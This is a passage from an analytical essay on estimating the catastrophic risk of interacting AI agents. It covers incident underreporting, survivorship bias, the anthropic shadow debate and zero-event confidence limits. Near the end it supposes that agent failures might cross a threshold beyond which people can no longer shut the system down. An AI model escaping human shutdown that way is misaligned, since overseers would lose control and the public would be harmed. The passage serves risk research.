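Companies probably report less than 2% of all failures, because the 9,001 exclude any failure that neither the company nor a journalist revealed. This would not hold if companies were especially likely to report failures that nobody else had noticed.

Allmendinger and colleagues also looked at what companies tell investors. US-listed companies must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would think important, and they can face legal action over misstatements. For 1,901 incidents, there were filings from both before and after the event. In half of these cases, the company didn't name the type of risk involved in either period. Filings covered the relevant type for 67% of system failures (breakdowns, errors and attacks), but for only 2% of harms to society at large,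 such as damage to democratic processes.

The 67% figure for system failures matters most here, because a runaway group of trading agents would count as one. It is less reassuring than it looks, because a company gets credit for mentioning the type of risk, and almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Only about 1% of the incidents led to new text that referred to what had happened, so even an investor who read every filing would rarely learn that a particular failure had occurred.

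Language models did most of the coding for this study, but they agreed closely with a human on a sample of 100 incidents. Even under a much looser test that counted any mention of any AI harm as a match, 26% of the incidents would still have none.

The law does not yet make many more failures public. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the reporting duties that existed in May 2026. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving some kinds of system, but nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to a few frontier developers. They cover only harms on a catastrophic scale, security breaches and losses of control, and neither requires public disclosure. Because these rules select strongly for severity, the reports will include few minor events,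 and outside researchers may never see them.

### What the databases keep

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that only a very small fraction of the incidents covered in the media enter the AI Incident Database, and almost all of those come from English-language articles. Researchers also cannot measure how much attention an incident got by counting the articles filed under it, because one keen contributor may have submitted most of them.

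Failures at well-known companies are more likely to be reported. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found 39 incidents for Tesla and 36 for Facebook, about 6% of the database each. Both companies have many users and get a lot of press attention, and the counts cannot separate the effects of the two. The paper also notes that volunteers submit and classify incidents by hand and may disagree about what an incident is, so some entries would not qualify under a stricter definition.

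Sudden failures are also more likely to be reported and studied. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that its method favours acute, alarming events with a legal trail. A child's gradual slide into dependence on a chatbot rarely includes a single event to report. This bias matters less for machine-speed failures, which are sudden by definition, but the databases may still be a better guide to crashes than to the gradual erosion of a system that later makes a crash worse.

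Counting entries is also a poor way to measure severity. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found two matching entries in 2024 and twelve in 2025. Both 2024 entries concerned one person's suicide. Of the 2025 entries, six described individual cases, three reported safety tests, and three were composite accounts, one of which drew on an OpenAI statement about its users. The twelve entries represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 conversations. Fitting a tail exponent to the unadjusted entries would treat a single death and a company-wide statistic as observations of the same kind.

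One product can also generate many entries, and the databases may record related events separately, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. The 444 price spikes in American Airlines shares on one day in 2021 raised the same counting problem, but stock exchanges timestamp their trades. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings, 865 had no recorded start date, so the date of the database entry was used instead. For almost half of the incidents, then, the databases don't show how long the failure stayed hidden. Long delays before failures come to light would also make the latest years of any list look safer than they were.

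Trends are no easier to read than totals. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes three things:

recorded failures = exposure × failures per unit of exposure × chance of being recorded

Suppose the use of agents grows tenfold, each hour of use becomes half as risky, and the chance that a failure gets recorded drops to a fifth of what it was. Five times as many failures now happen, but the number recorded stays the same (10 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1).

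The third factor probably does change. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes ways to insure AI agents, describes two opposing pressures on reporting to the AI Incident Database. People report more incidents when AI is in the news, but as AI becomes routine, each incident seems less worth reporting. The paper's judgement is that the second pressure is probably much stronger, so underreporting grows over time. If that is right, a flat count of reported AI incidents over the coming years would mean that actual incidents were increasing. Company figures have a different flaw. The number of accounts a company bans, for example, depends on how much it spends on finding abusers.

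Many entries also lack a cause, so nobody can select failures by their mechanism. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that insulted minority groups, whose entry attributes the event to "distributional bias". That is a broad type of problem, not an explanation of what went wrong in that chatbot. Under a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies would go much further by reconstructing the chain of events, analysing the root cause and sending that analysis to the authorities.

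### What researchers choose to study

Aviation has investigated its accidents for longer than almost any other industry, and under international rules, but its record still has gaps. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites an official count of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023, of which only 57% had a published final report. The missing reports cluster in countries with weak investigative capacity. Reporting of less serious incidents is often voluntary. In interviews that the paper cites, pilots flying in Greece said they feared blame and damage to their careers. Another study found that voluntary reporting tends to rise after accidents, which suggests that people report minor problems more readily once a major one has frightened them. News coverage per fatal accident also rose between 1996 and 2017 while fatal accidents became rarer, so newspaper readers could easily have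 concluded that flying was getting more dangerous.

Financial markets avoid some of this selection because exchanges store every trade, so a price crash leaves a record whether or not anyone notices it or wants to talk about it. *Market quality breakdowns in equities* (Gao and Mizrach, 2016) uses such data to look for breakdowns in US shares from 1993 to 2013, where a breakdown is an extreme price fall that reverses during the same trading day. The average daily frequency was 1.03%, which seems to mean that about one share in a hundred broke down on a typical day. In 2010–2013 it was 0.34%. If each year counts equally, the average before 2010 was about 1.2%, or three and a half times as high.

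Breakdowns were unusually rare in the years when flash crashes became famous. A 2019 article in The Conversation calls the crash of May 2010 the first to make headlines. That crash led to a joint report by two federal regulators, new trading rules and many academic papers, while the many breakdowns of the 1990s attracted nothing comparable. The AI Incident Database has an entry for the 2010 crash, and the reports filed under it include the Conversation article, which has one sentence on the thousands of mini flash crashes since 2010.

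An earlier version of the study, *Market Quality Breakdowns in Equities* (Gao and Mizrach, 2013), put the average at 0.64% for 1993–2011. The level depends on choices that changed between the versions, but both place the years from 2010 below the long-run average. Neither figure measures severity, and the 2010 crash was severe, so the attention it received was reasonable. But attention and headlines are poor evidence of when breakdowns began or whether they were becoming more common. Because the definition requires a reversal on the same day, the study doesn't cover falls that lasted.

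The choice of shares can also remove failures. Braun and colleagues measured how often prices recovered after mini flash crashes, using only the 478 S&P 500 companies that traded continuously through 2007 and 2008. This is a reasonable way to get comparable data, but it excluded some very large financial companies that had been in the index at the start of 2007. Bear Stearns and Countrywide were sold in distress and stopped trading by the middle of 2008. Lehman Brothers went bankrupt that September, and regulators seized Washington Mutual ten days later.

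The four missing companies are exactly the kind one would want in the sample. The 77 financial companies that remained averaged 33 events each, against 14 in the energy sector and about 3 among makers of household staples. Financial companies had 2,568 of the 5,529 events, including 717 at Morgan Stanley alone. If the four missing companies were like the average financial company, they would add about 130 events, or 2% of the total. If all four were like Morgan Stanley, they would add nearly 2,900 and raise the total by half. The true figure is probably well below that, since Lehman and the two companies sold earlier missed most or all of the surge in events in September and October 2008.

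The measured recovery rates may not be far off either. Braun and colleagues followed each price for only 100 trades, so a company's collapse weeks later would not affect them. The omission matters more for claims about what mini flash crashes lead to, because a list of only the companies still trading at the end of 2008 cannot show whether repeated crashes in a share were sometimes a symptom of a company about to fail. This is a serious gap even though Lehman's bad property loans were enough to cause its collapse without the crashes.

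Ranse (2025), in *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices*, illustrates how much such a choice can distort a result. He compared the 252 companies in an Indian index of smaller shares in September 2025 with all 1,437 that he believed had belonged to it since 2016. The survivors returned 26.17% a year, and the full group 21.23%. Of the full group, 16.1% had left the stock market, 33.1% had grown too big for the index, and 33.2% had shrunk too much to stay in it. The exact gap in returns is doubtful because the exchange does not publish past membership. Ranse had to reconstruct it from the value of shares traded, and he estimates that he got 85–90% of it right. He also points out that a sample of survivors can leave out successes as well as failures, so researchers need to check the direction of the error each time.

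### Which way the record leans

Large bank losses become public more often than small ones, so the public record fairly clearly makes the tail of the loss distribution look heavier than it is. The record of sudden AI failures that hurt identifiable people is probably biased in the same direction, because news editors favor dramatic cases, which the bank databases also over-represent. The bank figures are not a sound basis for correcting the AI record, however. Where the owner controls all the evidence, as with an experiment inside a company or a military system, the bias could easily run the other way, since a failure might be kept secret because it was serious.

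If most of the missing failures are minor, the true share of severe ones is smaller than in the record, which supports the reassuring argument. The missing failures may also count as extra evidence for it. In the earlier comparison, fifty bounded failures favoured the hypothesis that 1 failure in 10,000 becomes a catastrophe over the hypothesis that 1 in 100 does, but only by 1.64 to 1. If the record had captured only a tenth of the failures, there would have been 500, and all of them must have stayed bounded, since everyone would have heard about a catastrophe. For 500 independent failures, the ratio is about 145 to 1.

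However, the 450 unrecorded failures count only if each had a real chance of becoming a catastrophe. A purchasing agent's $40,000 overpayment had no such chance, and 450 failures like it would leave the ratio at 1.64. The failures that count nearly went badly wrong but, by luck, did little harm. They look minor from outside, so they are no more likely to pass the gates than failures that really were minor, and their owners have good reason to keep quiet about how close they came to catastrophe.

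Secrecy and news judgement could not hide a failure that ended civilization, though a lack of survivors could.

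## Whether our own survival biases the record

Missing cases distort an estimate less when someone has counted them. *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980) illustrates this. It contains memoranda that Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University, wrote during the Second World War. The Center for Naval Analyses published them thirty years after his death. Wald wanted to know how often a hit brought down an aircraft, but he had damage reports only from aircraft that came back.

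In the popular story, officers planned to add armour where returning aircraft had the most holes, and Wald told them to protect the engines instead, because aircraft hit there had not returned. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, finds very little evidence for the dramatic parts. Wald's memoranda are dry calculations and give the military no advice. The story has some basis, since Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits. Wald assumed that hits landed evenly across an aircraft, so if a part had few holes among the survivors, hits there were probably deadly.

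### What the count of lost aircraft adds

In Wald's main example, 400 aircraft set out and 380 returned. Of those, 320 had no hits, 32 had one, 20 had two, 4 had three, 2 had four and 2 had five. The returning aircraft survived a total of 102 hits, so an analyst who knew nothing else might conclude that hits were harmless.

Wald assumed that enemy fire caused all 20 losses and that an aircraft survived each hit with the same probability, q. An aircraft that takes two hits then returns with probability q². So for each aircraft that came back with two hits, about 1/q² would have taken two hits if the enemy had fired harmless dummy bullets. The same reasoning works for any number of hits, and the total has to equal the 80 aircraft that took at least one hit (60 that returned and 20 that did not):

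32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

The solution is q = 0.851, so about 15% of hits brought an aircraft down. Analysts later applied Wald's method to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

The 80 on the right-hand side comes from knowing how many aircraft set out. Without that number, the holes in the survivors are consistent with almost any value of q. If q were 1, 380 aircraft had set out and none were lost. If q were 0.5, 592 had set out and 212 were lost. The economists who corrected the bank-loss databases had no count of the missing losses either, so they had to assume a power law instead.

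### A model with nobody at the airfield

Nobody keeps such a count for civilizations. If a machine-speed failure had ended ours, no one would have been waiting at an airfield to record the loss. To show what this might do to an estimate of risk, Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, models a single possible disaster, such as the eruption of a supervolcano. P is the probability that the disaster happens in a given period, and Q is the probability that humans survive it if it does. The probability that people who are still alive will find the disaster in their past is

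P(event given survival) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković sets P, the probability of an eruption, at 0.5 and Q, the probability that people survive one, at 0.1. Of 20 planets like Earth, ten would have no eruption and keep their inhabitants. The other ten would have an eruption, and people would survive on only one of them. Eleven planets would still have inhabitants, and one of those would have an eruption in its past. The frequency among survivors would be 1/11, which is 5.5 times lower than the true probability of 1/2.

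He calls this ratio the overconfidence parameter. It equals (1 − P + PQ)/Q, and the table gives its value for some other cases.

| | Q = 0.99 | Q = 0.1 | Q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = 0.5 | 1.005 | 5.5 | 50.5 |
| P = 0.01 | 1.01 | 9.9 | 99 |

Deadlier disasters leave fewer witnesses, so the ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković concludes that if a disaster would kill everyone, the past gives no grounds for confidence about the future. His example is the Toba eruption in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, which on one speculative account left only about 1,000 people alive. If P is 0.5, an eruption of that size or slightly larger has an even chance of happening in a million years.

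### The claims about extinction

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) named the effect and applied it to asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. It argues that estimates from past frequencies are systematically too low for any disaster that would destroy observers. Its most extreme conclusion is that, for events that would certainly kill everyone, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) quotes this conclusion and disputes the argument.

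Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had made a similar argument in *Nature* in 2005. If intelligent life needs at least 4.6 billion years to appear, they argued, Earth's survival for that long does not let us reject, even at 99% confidence, the hypothesis that something typically sterilises a region of space like ours every 1,000 years. Observers would find that their own planet had escaped however often it happened.

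Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall raised the concern again in 2019, when they estimated humanity's natural extinction rate. If humans could evolve only during a 10-million-year period without an asteroid impact, then all humans will find such a period in their past. They warned that a rate inferred from that period could be misleading, and looked for ways to correct it.

### Thomas's reply

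Thomas accepts the arithmetic that leads to 1/11 but thinks it is the wrong calculation for someone studying the past, who knows the frequency in a survivor's record and wants to infer P. The arithmetic starts from a known P and gives the frequency to expect in that record.

He imagines a series of generations on Earth, with a possible eruption before each. Jack belongs to generation n. He knows Q, and he finds k eruptions in the geological record, none of them fatal. In each period there was either no eruption, with probability 1 − p, or an eruption that people survived, with probability p × q. Multiplying these together for a record with k eruptions gives

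likelihood = p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) × q^k

When Jack compares two values of p, the factor q^k is the same for both and cancels. What remains is the formula for a coin that lands heads k times in n tosses, which is highest when p equals k/n. Therefore, with a long enough record, Jack should become confident that P is close to the observed frequency, just as he would with a coin.

To see what happens to the factor of 5.5, suppose that Jack's record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, that Q is 0.1, and that P is either 1/2 or 1/11.

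| | If P = 1/2 | If P = 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that people survive all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance that survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 9.9% |
| Chance of both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

Among survivors, a record of one eruption in 11 periods favours the dangerous hypothesis by about 4 to 1. Ćirković and his co-authors worry about this effect. But survival itself favours the safer hypothesis by about 281 to 1, because a planet with an eruption every other period would almost certainly be dead by now. Together, the record and our survival favour P = 1/11 by 72 to 1, the same ratio as for a coin that landed heads once in 11 tosses.

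Thomas describes the mistake as a form of base-rate neglect. A doctor makes the same mistake when interpreting a negative test result without considering how likely the patient was to have the disease before the test. Thomas says he finds the exact position of Ćirković and colleagues hard to decipher, so they may not be making quite this mistake, but it is easy to make with the 5.5.

The same mathematics applies where nobody's life is at stake. In another of Thomas's examples, Jacob tosses a coin to measure its bias while his dog watches. Each time the coin lands heads, the dog barks with a known probability. The dog stays silent throughout, which suggests there were few heads. But Jacob has counted the heads, so he learns nothing more about the coin from the silence.

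If every eruption is fatal, Jack is bound to find none in his past. His position looks like that of a woman who fishes with a net whose holes are six inches wide. She catches only large fish, which tells her almost nothing about how many small fish the pond contains. Thomas points out that this holds only because the size of the holes doesn't depend on which fish are in the pond. If someone had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes would be strong evidence that there were no small fish. Jack's existence in generation n is like the designed net, because it depends on how often eruptions happen. Just as a thousand tails in a row would convince anyone that a coin rarely lands heads, a thousand generations without a fatal eruption should convince Jack that fatal eruptions are rare.

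Thomas finds similar omissions in the other two papers. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors began with the 200,000 years that humans have existed. Before any correction, this favours an extinction rate of 1 in 100 million a year over a rate of 1 in 14,000 by about a million to one. To remove the suspected bias, they took it as given that humans had lasted long enough to become observers, meaning a species able to collect and analyse evidence about its own survival. In the extreme case where humans became observers only just now, the correction reduces the ratio to one to one. Thomas replies that lasting long enough to become observers is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. When he includes it, along with the fact that humans have already become observers, he gets the original ratio again.

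Tegmark and Bostrom considered our survival biased evidence about the risk of vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. They instead used the date when Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that had formed early. Earth's late formation let them conclude, with 95% confidence, that the average time before such an event is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas counts our survival as evidence, using the whole 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang, and gets a more reassuring bound of at least 4.5 billion years.

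### Jack, Jill and the evidence of who one is

One might object that Jacob would still have been there if his dog had barked, whereas Jack could not have lived to study a fatal eruption. Thomas answers with Jill, who lives on Mars, where nothing threatens her species. She studies Earth's history and finds the same record as Jack. She could have found a dead planet, so her evidence has no survivorship bias, and she can treat the eruptions like coin tosses.

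Jack and Jill can both know Q, the history of Earth and the fact that Jack and Jill exist. The only relevant difference is that Jack knows "I am Jack" and Jill knows "I am Jill". This would justify different estimates of P only if being Jack rather than Jill were more likely under some values of P than under others. But both exist whatever P is, so the natural view is that being Jack and being Jill are equally likely under every value. Jack should therefore agree with Jill. He also did not know in advance that Earth had escaped, because before he learned who he was, he might have been Jill.

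Self-locating evidence is knowledge of who, where or when one is, and it sometimes affects beliefs about the world. Suppose a man doesn't know who he is, only that the world contains either 10 people or 100. Learning that he is Jacob is ten times as likely in the smaller world (1 in 10 against 1 in 100), so it shifts his belief towards a small population. Fatal eruptions reduce the number of people who ever live, so similar reasoning could make the probability that Jack or Jill assigns to an eruption differ from its actual chance.

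Thomas avoids the problem by holding that people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, when they know who they are, and should not worry much about what they would have believed while ignorant of their identity. He thinks it would be odd if estimating a coin's bias depended on how many people the toss might bring into existence. The principle is plausible, but philosophers dispute it, as Thomas expects. A defender of the shadow could also hold that Jack may reasonably start with unequal probabilities for being Jack and being Jill. But Jill could do the same, so this would not restore the contrast between someone whose life depended on the outcome and someone whose life did not.

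### Where a defender can resist

The simplest defence is to take survival as given, because nobody could observe the alternative. This removes the top row of the table and leaves the 4 to 1 ratio in favour of danger.

Survivors who ignore the evidence of their own survival can make bad decisions. Suppose that one of two ferries sinks on 99% of its crossings and the other on 1%. A passenger picks one at random, arrives safely and has to go back. If she learned nothing from surviving, she would have no reason to prefer the ferry that brought her. But passengers who return on the same ferry survive both crossings 49% of the time, and those who switch survive both only 1% of the time. She should therefore take the same ferry back, because her safe arrival is evidence that it is the safer one.

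*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, a blog post by Jessica Taylor, tests the defence against two established theories of self-locating evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they had been picked at random from all the observers in their world. The self-indication assumption adds that their existence is evidence for worlds with more observers. The two theories can disagree sharply. In the doomsday argument, someone who finds herself among the first billion humans uses the self-sampling assumption to favour a total of one billion humans over a total of one trillion by 1,000 to 1. Under the self-indication assumption, the larger total starts with a 1,000 to 1 advantage, which cancels that effect.

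Taylor applies both theories to the Cold War. In the example, humanity's latent nuclear risk is either high, with a 99% chance that a cold war kills everyone, or low, with a 10% chance. A billion people live before the war and, if humanity survives, another billion live after it. Before the date is considered, the self-sampling assumption gives the high-risk hypothesis a probability of 50% and the self-indication assumption gives it about 44%. For someone living after the war, both give it 1.1%. An ordinary calculation gives the same result, odds of 90 to 1 in favor of low risk, because survival had a probability of 90% under low risk and 1% under high risk. The theories agree because every surviving world has the same population. Taylor challenges anyone who still believes in the shadow to state a general theory that produces it, so that others can test the theory on different cases.

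The anthropic shadow is easier to defend if there are other inhabited planets. In an online discussion of Thomas's paper, also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the writer Scott Alexander points out that most planets, perhaps 99.9%, cannot support life. It is unsurprising that we live on one that can, because we could not have found ourselves on any of the others. He asks why selection can't also explain our luck in avoiding disasters.

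Selection can explain why people find themselves on a safe planet, but the planet is still safe. Earth's long history of life is good evidence that Earth is habitable, though poor evidence that other planets are. The same reasoning applies to eruptions if their frequency varies from planet to planet. Suppose half of all planets have a P of 1/2 and half have a P of 1/11, with Q at 0.1 as before. Among inhabitants who find one eruption in 11 periods, about 72 out of 73 will live on the safer kind of planet.

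The argument is harder to settle for a hazard that is equally common everywhere, such as one fixed by the laws of physics. With enough planets, some will have survivors however dangerous the hazard is. A defender can then argue that we are a random sample of observers at our stage of their planet's history. Every such observer comes from a planet that survived, so on this view our survival is no evidence of how dangerous the hazard is, and the evidence favours P = 1/2 by 4 to 1 after all.

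This result depends on whom the defender counts. Suppose the sample also includes everyone who lived at earlier stages, and each generation is the same size. A dangerous universe then contains many people who lived early and few who lived as late as we do, so the same record favours P = 1/11 by about 13 to 1. Under the self-indication assumption, it favours P = 1/11 by 72 to 1 regardless of whom we count. To get a shadow, the defender has to compare us only with observers at our own stage, and it is hard to say when aliens would be at that stage. It could be when their planet is 4.5 billion years old, or when they have had language for 100,000 years.

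Thomas therefore has the stronger argument for hazards that differ between planets, while the shadow depends on a very particular choice for hazards that are the same on every planet. The danger from interacting AI agents would fall somewhere in between, because some of it may come from facts about software that would hold on any planet and some from how people here build and supervise the agents.

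### When survivability is the question

Whoever is right about the anthropic shadow, it hardly affects the number of glitches on record. Even if 1 machine-speed failure in 100 ended civilization, Q would be 0.99, and survivors would observe a frequency at most about 1% too low. The reporting filter distorts the record far more, as the bank databases showed.

The reassuring argument, however, is about how often people survive failures, Q, rather than how often failures happen. Jack knows Q and wants to find P, whereas someone studying glitches can count the failures and wants to know whether they could have ended in catastrophe. The factor q^k, which cancelled in Thomas's calculation, is now the part that matters.

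We can still use the likelihood to answer this, because one factor contains only p and the other contains only q. A record of k survived failures is q^k times as likely as it would be if we were certain to survive each one. In the example, the record of one eruption in 11 periods is about 718 times as likely under p = 1/11 and q = 1 as under p = 1/2 and q = 0.1. A factor of about 72 comes from the frequency of eruptions, and a factor of 10 comes from surviving the one that happened.

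If Jack should reason like Jill, surviving failures is ordinary evidence that such failures are survivable. The evidence may still be weak, since the 50 bounded failures in the earlier comparison favoured the safer hypothesis by only 1.64 to 1.

For someone who takes survival as given, the record shows only the frequency of failures among survivors, PQ/(1 − P + PQ), and many pairs of values produce the same frequency. It is 1/11 when P is 1/11 and Q is 1, when P is 1/2 and Q is 1/10, and when P is 10/11 and Q is 1/100. Such a person cannot tell from the record whether they live in a world with a few harmless failures or one with many deadly failures and very lucky inhabitants. If they initially thought these two possibilities equally likely, they would still think so after any number of bounded failures.

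Even a defender of the shadow could learn about Q if engineers measured P independently, for example by running the same systems in isolation. Suppose the tests and the historical record both showed a failure in half of all periods. Fatal failures could not then be common, because if Q were 0.1, survivors would find failures in only one period out of 11. The tests would have to reproduce real conditions closely, which is difficult for agents that interact with people and markets.

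### Cases chosen because they survived

All of these calculations assume that the analyst has not already discarded the failures that went badly. In Thomas's example, David wants to know whether a Mediterranean diet is good for the heart, so he finds ten people aged 100 who follow it. None of them has had a fatal heart attack. He would have found this even if the diet were harmful, because a few people live to 100 on almost any diet and he looked only at them.

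If David had instead picked ten people at random when they were young, and all ten had lived to 100, that would be strong evidence for the diet. If, for illustration, the chance of reaching 100 is 3% on a healthy diet and 1% on an unhealthy one, that result would favour the diet being healthy by 3^10 (about 59,000) to 1. For the ten people David sought out, the ratio is 1 to 1, even if their medical records are identical to those of the randomly chosen ten.

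An analyst who includes a price fall only if the price recovered makes the same mistake David made with the centenarians, as does anyone who collects examples of automated failures that turned out to be harmless. This error comes from how the analyst chose the cases, so it doesn't depend on who is right about the shadow. Earth's disasters can't harm Jill, but she would learn no more than Jack from a list that left out the bad ones.

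Thomas doesn't think either group of centenarians matches Jack's position exactly. Jack did not choose Earth because it had survived, but he also did not choose it at the start and wait to see what happened. An analyst who lists deployments before anything goes wrong, as proposed earlier, would be in a better position than Jack. The list would still depend on the analyst's own survival, but not on which failures looked bounded afterwards.

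### Disasters that leave witnesses

The anthropic shadow hides only failures that leave nobody able to study them. These include extinction and perhaps a collapse so deep that survivors could not keep or read records. Less severe disasters are not hidden. If a cascade among AI agents shut down a continent's power grid for a month and killed a million people, billions of others would know about it.

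Taylor credits Michael Vassar with a version of this point about nuclear war. A nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, and the survivors would rebuild. If the risk of nuclear war were high, many observers would live after the first one and find the remains of its victims. A theory that we have been extremely lucky has to explain why we escaped survivable nuclear wars as well as ones that would have killed everyone.

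For machine-speed failures, this provides some evidence that both sides can accept. Suppose that their severities follow a power law with α = 1 that extends to catastrophes, so that failures at least a tenth as severe as a catastrophe are ten times as common as catastrophes. If 1 failure in 100 is a catastrophe, another 9 in 100 are survivable disasters at least a tenth as severe. A record of 50 independent failures with no such disaster would then have a probability of less than 1%, even for someone who takes survival as given. If only 1 failure in 10,000 is a catastrophe, the probability is about 96%. The likelihood ratio is about 112 to 1 in favour of the lower catastrophe rate, compared with 1.64 to 1 from the absence of catastrophes alone.

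The large ratio comes from assuming that failures span a continuous range of severity, from severe to catastrophic. Earthquakes behave roughly like this, with many moderate ones for each very large one. Failures among AI agents might instead have a threshold beyond which people can no longer shut the system down. Failures would then be either small glitches or catastrophes, with little in between, and the absence of mid-sized disasters would be almost no evidence about the risk.

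## What a short record without a catastrophe can rule out

Suppose our survival counts as ordinary evidence, which is the assumption most favorable to the reassuring argument. If interacting automated systems could have caused a catastrophe over the past T years and none occurred, a high rate of catastrophe is hard to believe, and a short calculation shows how high. Readers who reject the assumption can replace "catastrophe" with "survivable disaster" throughout, since machine-speed failures have caused none of those either.

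### The rule of three

If catastrophes happen independently at an average rate of λ (lambda) a year, the chance of none in T years is e^(−λT). That chance shrinks as the rate rises, and it reaches 5% when

λ = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

If a period of length T passes without a catastrophe, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate is about 3/T. At any higher rate, more than 95% of such periods would contain at least one catastrophe. This shortcut, called the rule of three, also works for separate trials. After n operations without a death, the limit on the risk per operation is about 3/n.

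Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In 1995, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for surgeons who were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their endoscopic operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 such operations can't rule out a 3% risk of death.

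The shortcut 3/n overstates the upper limit when trials are few. For three trials it gives 100%, while the exact limit is 63%. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, Richard Browne suggests 3/(n + 1.7), which is accurate to about 1% for three or more trials.

By December 2026, 16.6 years will have passed since the flash crash of May 2010. If no catastrophe has occurred by then, the upper limit on the rate will be 3/16.6, or 0.18 a year. At that rate, the chance of a catastrophe within the next ten years is 84%. It would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show from the record alone that the risk is below 1% a century.

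The limit depends on the starting date chosen. Counting from the stock market crash of October 1987, in which computerised selling played some part, would more than double T and lower the limit to about 0.08 a year. But it would also treat a 1987 trading floor as the same kind of exposure as today's markets.

### Why the limit is not an estimate

The record is strong evidence against a catastrophe rate of 0.18 a year or higher. All lower rates are still possible, so 0.18 is not an estimate of the actual rate.

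| True rate of catastrophe | Chance of 16.6 years without one |
|---|---|
| One every 5 years | 3.6% |
| One every 10 years | 19% |
| One every 100 years | 85% |
| One every 1,000 years | 98% |
| One every 10,000 years | 99.8% |

A short record without a catastrophe gives someone who expected one every five years good reason to lower that estimate. It is very little help in deciding between one every 100 years and one every 10,000 years, because the quiet years favour the lower rate by only 1.18 to 1. Most of the serious disagreement is among rates that the record can't distinguish.

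Treating limits as estimates also leads to contradictions. Suppose ten kinds of system, such as exchanges, power grids and hospitals, have each gone the same 16.6 years without a catastrophe. Each has a limit of 0.18 catastrophes a year, and these limits add up to 1.8. Yet the ten together have also had no catastrophe in those 16.6 years, so their joint limit is 0.18. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns of this problem in medicine, where pessimism accumulates when limits are combined and can spoil a comparison between treatments.

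### Counting glitches instead of years

An obvious way to learn more from a short record is to count failures instead of years. The record covers only 16.6 years, but there may have been thousands of glitches in that time, and each was a chance for something worse.

Let N be the number of failures that people survived. The rule of three limits the lethality of a failure, meaning the chance that it becomes a catastrophe, to about 3/N. But N failures in T years is N/T failures a year, so the limit on catastrophes a year is

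(3/N) × (N/T) = 3/T

Counting more failures does not lower the upper limit on catastrophes per year. If an analyst with a strict definition counts 33 failures in 16.6 years without a catastrophe, or about two a year, each could have up to about a 9% chance of causing one. An analyst with a loose definition might count 1,660 over the same period, or 100 a year, which lowers the limit for each failure to 0.18%. Both analysts get an upper limit of 0.18 catastrophes a year. Similarly, the 18,520 sudden price moves that Johnson and colleagues counted in about five years give the same annual limit as five years without a catastrophe in which nobody counted failures.

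The limit per failure is useful when the number of failures is about to change. If engineers halve the annual number of failures without making the rest more dangerous, the annual limit halves too. The limit per failure is also useful to someone facing one particular failure, though a few dozen cases provide little reassurance, since thirty survived failures are compatible with a lethality of up to 9.5%.

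### From a limit to a forecast

To turn a quiet record into a probability for the next ten years, one needs a prior, a distribution that describes which rates seemed plausible before the record began. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked this out for a program that has run for some time without failing. Their formula applies equally to a civilization:

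chance of no catastrophe in the next t years = ((b + T) / (b + T + t))^a

The numbers a and b describe the prior. Roughly, b acts like extra years of experience before the record began, and a like the number of catastrophes in those years. Setting a to 1 and b to 0 gives a flat prior, under which all rates are equally plausible, and the formula becomes T/(T + t). The chance that a quiet period of any length will continue for as long again is then one half. The average estimate of the rate is 1/T, or 0.06 a year after 16.6 years, which is a third of the limit.

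The flat prior is not neutral, because it puts as much weight on rates between 100 and 101 catastrophes a year as on rates between 0 and 1. Littlewood and Strigini themselves call it rather unrealistic. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for assuming little, gives more weight to low rates. It has a = 1/2 and b = 0, so the chance of a period without a catastrophe is the square root of the flat-prior answer.

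| Value of a, with b = 0 | Chance of a catastrophe within 10 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (flat prior) | 38% | 86% |
| 1/2 (Jeffreys prior) | 21% | 62% |
| 1/10 | 4.6% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 0.5% | 1.9% |

Every row uses the same 16.6 years without a catastrophe. Letting the parameter *a* shrink to zero, a common way of expressing ignorance, fails completely here. Littlewood and Strigini note that this approach works tolerably when there are some failures to learn from but breaks down when there are none.

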